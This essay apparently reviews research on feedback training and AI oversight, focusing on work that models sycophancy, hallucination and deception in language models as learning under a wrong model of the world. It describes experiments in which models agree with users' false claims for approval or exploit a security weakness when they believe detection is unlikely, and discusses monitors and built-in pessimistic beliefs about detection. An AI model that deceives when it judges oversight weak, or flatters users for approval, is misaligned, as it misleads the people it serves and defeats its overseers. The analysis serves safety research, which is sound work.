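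Keeping the overseer fixed prevents the system from changing the standard it has to meet. When Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model instead of the latest one, training became much more stable and reached about the same performance as before the collapse, but the labels still contained the original model's mistakes. In the padding example, a fixed overseer would keep overvaluing wrong answers, as would a new one with the same blind spot.

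A panel of overseers can help if its members make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from several model families matched human raters better than one large judge. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human raters' scores, so consistency isn't a substitute for outside evidence.

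Engineers can use withheld evidence to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, and that a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems, about 170, was enough to locate the peak. Stopping there preserves the gains from majority-vote training but doesn't add to them. If engineers use the same sample to choose among many training runs, they will tend to pick runs that did well on it by luck.

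Liang and colleagues instead have evaluators use extra evidence that the assistant can't influence. A language model without access to the assistant's conversation simulates what happens after the customer's decision, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after learning the simulated outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic about the product.

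In their shopping study, people rated the assistant trained this way 3.69 out of 5 at first and 3.71 once they knew the outcome. Their purchases scored 0.43 on average and 23% of them regretted their decision, compared with −0.16 and 64% for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. A shopping simulation only needs to check whether the product has the required feature, but Liang and colleagues expect that decisions with longer and more complicated consequences will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

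## Language models treated as misspecified learners

A language model can learn from feedback without retraining by reading a record of its earlier answers and their scores. Xu and colleagues treat such a model as a misspecified learner. They argue that sycophancy, hallucination and deception persist because each can be the best choice under a wrong model of the world.

Their account of hallucination relabels the approval example, so that the assistant gives either a fluent false answer or a true one that may sound less sure, rather than agreeing or correcting. The same analysis covers simple deception, such as giving a plausible answer instead of admitting ignorance. The mathematics is the same, including the thresholds of one half, but it doesn't show that real models confuse fluency with truth in this way.

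### A definition of safety

Xu and colleagues call a system safe if none of its Berk–Nash rationalizable actions is unsafe. Any action that a learner keeps returning to must be rationalizable, so a system that passes this test will eventually stop taking unsafe actions. They consider this test stricter than checking a fixed policy against a model of the world, as Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". That model might be wrong, and the system might go on learning after the check.

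But their test also relies on a correct model, because the rationalizable actions depend on the true process. Suppose engineers think that users approve of agreement 45% of the time and of corrections 70% of the time. On those figures, only correcting is rationalizable, so the assistant passes. If the true figure for agreement is 55%, both actions are rationalizable and the assistant should have failed.

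The definition also allows any finite number of unsafe actions, and one could cause a disaster. To apply it, engineers would need to know the system's model class, which nobody has written down for a language model. Even with an explicit class, the computation is hard. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* proposes an algorithm that discards implausible models and searches more finely among the rest, but the algorithm only approximates a smoothed version of equilibrium.

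### The approval experiment

In the first experiment by Xu and colleagues, a simulated user makes a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. The language model must either agree or correct the user, and then receives a score of one or zero. The model is prompted to maximise user satisfaction and to check the record for what actually earns reward.

The researchers tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They varied the two approval rates over a 10 by 10 grid and ran each combination with ten random seeds. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model saw only the ten most recent ones. The researchers measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched actions in the last ten rounds.

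| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Prediction of the theory | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below half | Above half | Correct | Almost always corrected |
| Above half | Below half | Agree | Almost always agreed |
| Above half | Above half | Either habit can last | Varied widely, and often stuck with agreeing |
| Below half | Below half | Keep switching | Switched more than in the other three cases |

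Xu and colleagues say this evidence "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models", in which the learner knows both approval rates and takes the better action. The first two rows can't rule them out, because in those rows the better action is also the one Xu and colleagues' theory predicts.

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers cite the wide spread in how often models agreed when both rates were high, but that spread includes both grid points where agreeing earns more and grid points where correcting earns more. A learner that always found the better action would agree at about half of these points and correct at the rest, which would also produce a wide spread. Runs that ended differently at the same grid point would be stronger evidence.

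The frequent switching in the last row is evidence that the models don't behave like a learner that knows both rates. It doesn't show that they assume the two rates add up to one, because learners without that assumption would switch too.

### Other learners that fit the pattern

One candidate, which Xu and colleagues don't test, is to repeat the last action after approval and switch after disapproval. We calculate that this rule switches in about 65% of rounds if the approval rates for agreeing and correcting are 0.3 and 0.4, but in only 24% if they are 0.7 and 0.8. It therefore switches more often when both rates are low, without any model of what users want.

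It fits the first row less well. With rates of 0.3 and 0.8, the rule would agree in 22% of rounds, but the language models almost never agreed there.

A learner with a separate estimate for each action and a short memory fits the results better. It assumes 50% approval for any action missing from its record and always takes the action with the higher estimate. With easily pleased users, its first action gets more than 50% approval, so it rarely tries the other. With users who are hard to please, its estimate for the current action soon falls below 50%, and it switches. After ten rounds, the evidence against the old action has dropped out of its record, so the estimate for that action returns to 50%. This learner reproduces all four rows, including the threshold at one half, although its model class contains the truth.

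Some evidence suggests that language models neglect untried options. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a tendency to exploit known rewards at the expense of exploration.

The short record also makes the experiment a poor test of long-run behaviour. The theorem behind the predictions assumes that beliefs reflect the learner's whole history. If an assistant always agrees and earns 70% approval, a given ten rounds have about a 5% chance of containing four or fewer approvals. A one-parameter learner that saw only those rounds would switch to correcting, so its "locked-in" habit of agreeing wouldn't be permanent.

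The researchers also did not update any model's weights. They rely on theoretical work that interprets learning from a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference, for which the evidence is mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) supports this interpretation in simple cases and suggests that poor priors, rather than faulty updating, may explain worse results in complex ones. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) finds that models can learn from rewards in a prompt, but that this depends heavily on two choices in the set-up. The experiment can't show that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model in such a trap, because it didn't include that training.

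The closest comparison is *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), in which DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose repeatedly between two planets that each yielded gold on 25% of visits. At the least random setting, the models switched after only 3 to 9% of failures. In at least 90% of runs, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. This behavior fits neither cycling nor a rule of switching after failure.

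When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one in at least 95% of rounds, consistent with the first two rows of the table.

The two studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell why their results for low rates differ. One possible explanation, which favours Xu and colleagues, is that "agree" and "correct" are opposites, so a model might treat the failure of one as evidence for the other. It would have no such reason to link two planets.

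### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate these learners by writing the record themselves, instead of letting the model's choices produce it. Consider two constructed records of ten rounds, each with eight agreements and two corrections, and each ending with an agreement:

- **Record A:** users approved of six agreements and both corrections.
- **Record B:** users approved of two agreements and neither correction.

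The one-parameter learner counts both approved agreements and disapproved corrections as evidence for agreeing, which gives it six pieces of evidence in record A and four in record B. The explanations then predict different choices in the next round.

| Learner | After record A | After record B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the two rates add up to one | Agree | Correct |
| Estimates the two rates separately | Correct | Agree |
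| Repeats after approval and switches after disapproval | Depends on the last score | Depends on the last score |
| Keeps to its most frequent action | Agree | Agree |

Changing the order of the agreements would show whether the last score matters. Researchers could then replace "agree" and "correct" with neutral labels. If the first pattern disappeared, that would mean the words' meanings link the two actions.

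Researchers could also make the preferred action unavailable in some rounds. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, use this method to distinguish choices guided by evidence from simple repetition of earlier choices. Players sample four buttons to find the one that most often shows red, and up to three are blocked in each round.

Their results also suggest testing models with different amounts of reasoning, because a pattern found in quick answers may not hold when the same model reasons at length. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 sampled the buttons almost independently of the evidence. After 15 rounds, the average probability that its final choice was right, given what it had seen, was 52%. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%.

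Even a clear pattern of choices wouldn't establish what a model believes. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, using a task in which a model learns a user's preferences and recommends one of three flights. They tested three versions of a model from earlier work by Qiu and others. The version without fine-tuning matched an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as expected by chance. The version fine-tuned on that assistant's recommendations matched it in 84% of cases, and the version fine-tuned on the user's true choices matched it in 69%.

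Tsvilodub and colleagues then decoded beliefs about the user from the internal activations of both fine-tuned models, but could not do so for the original model. Altering these beliefs partly changed the recommendations of the model trained on the Bayesian assistant. Researchers could support the account in *Epistemic Traps* by finding an internal estimate of how much users reward agreement and showing that raising it makes a model expect less approval for corrections.

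### When deception depends on the risk of detection

Xu and colleagues model more serious deception differently. The system can act honestly for a guaranteed payoff, or deceive for a larger payoff if it succeeds and a loss if it is caught. The system is given the payoffs but has to learn the probability of detection, and it can only consider probabilities within some interval.

In their experiment, honesty pays 10, successful deception pays 100, and detected deception pays −100. If the system thinks the chance of detection is p, it expects deception to pay

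100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p,

which equals 10 when p is 0.45. Suppose the true chance is above 0.45, so that honesty really is better. What the system does then depends on which chances it can consider.

- **All below 0.45.** If the system deceives, its estimate moves towards the truth but stops at the top of the interval. Deception still looks better, so it is the only rationalizable action.
- **Some below and some above 0.45.** If the system deceives often enough, it learns that the risk is too high and stops. If it stays honest, it learns nothing about detection. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium and deception is not, but both actions are rationalizable.
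- **All above 0.45.** Deception looks worse under every belief that the system can hold, so honesty is the only rationalizable action.

In the middle case, honesty depends on the system's ignorance of the chance of detection rather than on a poor fit between its model and the data. The model predicts the results of honesty perfectly, and its interval may contain the true chance of detection. But honest behaviour produces no evidence about detection, so every value in the interval fits equally well. The system stays honest if it happens to believe that the risk is high, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

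Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment" because an optimistic belief would fit the same record and favour deception. But a Bayesian learner with a complete record would eventually stop deceiving. As its attempts accumulated, its estimate of the chance of detection would approach the true value, or the top of its interval if the true value were higher, and both are above 0.45. Under the proposed definition of safety, this learner is unsafe because deception is rationalizable, even though it would deceive only a finite number of times.

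Xu and colleagues also say that beliefs, not the size of penalties, govern deception. Their formula only partly supports this, because the threshold depends on the penalty, though not on the true chance of detection. If a system can't believe in a risk above 10%, a penalty over 800 makes deception look worse than honesty at that 10% belief. A severe enough penalty would therefore move this system from the first case to the middle one, where experience can stop it from deceiving.

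### Three prompts about risk

To test the risk model, Xu and colleagues gave the same six language models a choice between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, with the payoffs above. They varied the true chance of detection from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used ten seeds for each setting. Each run again lasted 50 rounds, with the last ten on record. They used three prompts to impose different beliefs and measured how often the models exploited the weakness in the last 20 rounds.

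| Role in the prompt | Belief about detection that the prompt imposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker testing a system's defences | Below 10% | Exploited nearly every time, even as detection became certain |
| Uncertain decision-maker | Frequency of detection so far, kept between 10% and 60% | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop above 0.45 |
| Cautious security researcher | Above 90% | Almost never exploited, even when there was no risk |

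The results match the theory, but the prompts did more than limit what the models could believe. The hacker's prompt included an instruction to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The cautious researcher's prompt made safety its highest priority, which is a goal and not a belief about risk. A model that simply followed these instructions would produce the first and last rows of the table. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can make behaviour insensitive to evidence, but not that a belief about detection causes the insensitivity.

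The result in the middle row may reflect the model's memory more than its beliefs. If the true chance of detection were 80%, this prompt would set the estimate at 60% after enough attempts. Exploiting would then have an expected payoff of −20, so a model with a complete record should stop. If the record holds only the last ten rounds, ten honest rounds in a row erase every past attempt, and the model may try again.

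Changing the payoffs would help show whether a model is acting on its beliefs or following its instructions. Suppose the hacker believes that the chance of detection is 5%. If the penalty rises to 10,000, it should expect to lose 405 by exploiting the weakness, and should report it instead. A model that is only playing the role would probably still exploit it. Likewise, if the cautious researcher believes the chance is 95% and cares only about payoffs, it should exploit the weakness for a prize of 10,000. If it still refuses, the more likely reason is its instruction to put safety first.

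Researchers could also try to change a model's beliefs without giving it instructions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a Bayesian account of both learning from a prompt and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. If steering can change only the model's estimate of risk, researchers could test whether its choices change too while its role and stated goals stay the same.

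### Building in pessimistic beliefs

Xu and colleagues conclude from the risk model that engineers should design what a system can believe, instead of relying only on rewards. They call this *subjective model engineering*. A system that can't believe the chance of detection is below the threshold will never find deception worthwhile, whatever the true chance is. This could be useful when oversight is weak, since a system that learned the true risk would also learn when it could deceive without being caught.

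The protection has limits even within the model. Suppose a system always believes that the chance of detection is at least 90%. With the other payoffs unchanged, a system at that minimum would still prefer deception to honesty if successful deception were worth more than 1,000. Engineers would therefore need to set the minimum high enough for the largest payoff that successful deception could bring.

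Built-in pessimism is also a belief that evidence can't correct. The cautious system avoids the act and so gets no evidence about detection, and even evidence from elsewhere couldn't bring its estimate below the built-in minimum. In the experiment, it loses 90 per round as a result when there is no risk. That loss may be welcome when the act is wrong anyway, but the same belief could do harm in other tasks. For example, a security auditor that can't believe detection is unlikely couldn't recognise that an alarm system doesn't work.

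Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to build in such beliefs, though their experiments test only prompts:

- **A separate risk module.** Engineers would design it so that it can't report a risk below a set minimum. The rest of the system would still have to rely on its reports. If later training rewarded results, the system might learn to discount them.
- **Different training data.** Developers would include more examples of failure and caution. This could make optimistic beliefs unlikely at first, but a Bayesian learner that gives them any weight at all can return to them when the evidence supports them.
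- **Removing internal circuits.** Researchers would find the parts of a network that represent a low chance of detection and disable them. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues altered beliefs inside the flight-recommending model, no single layer or position in the text carried the effect, which suggests that a belief may be hard to cut out cleanly.

A different remedy would be to make the system value honesty more than successful deception. In the risk model, it would then have no reason to deceive, whatever it believed about detection, and it could learn the true risk without becoming dangerous. But engineers would have to get the system's goals right, and designing its beliefs was meant to avoid that difficulty.
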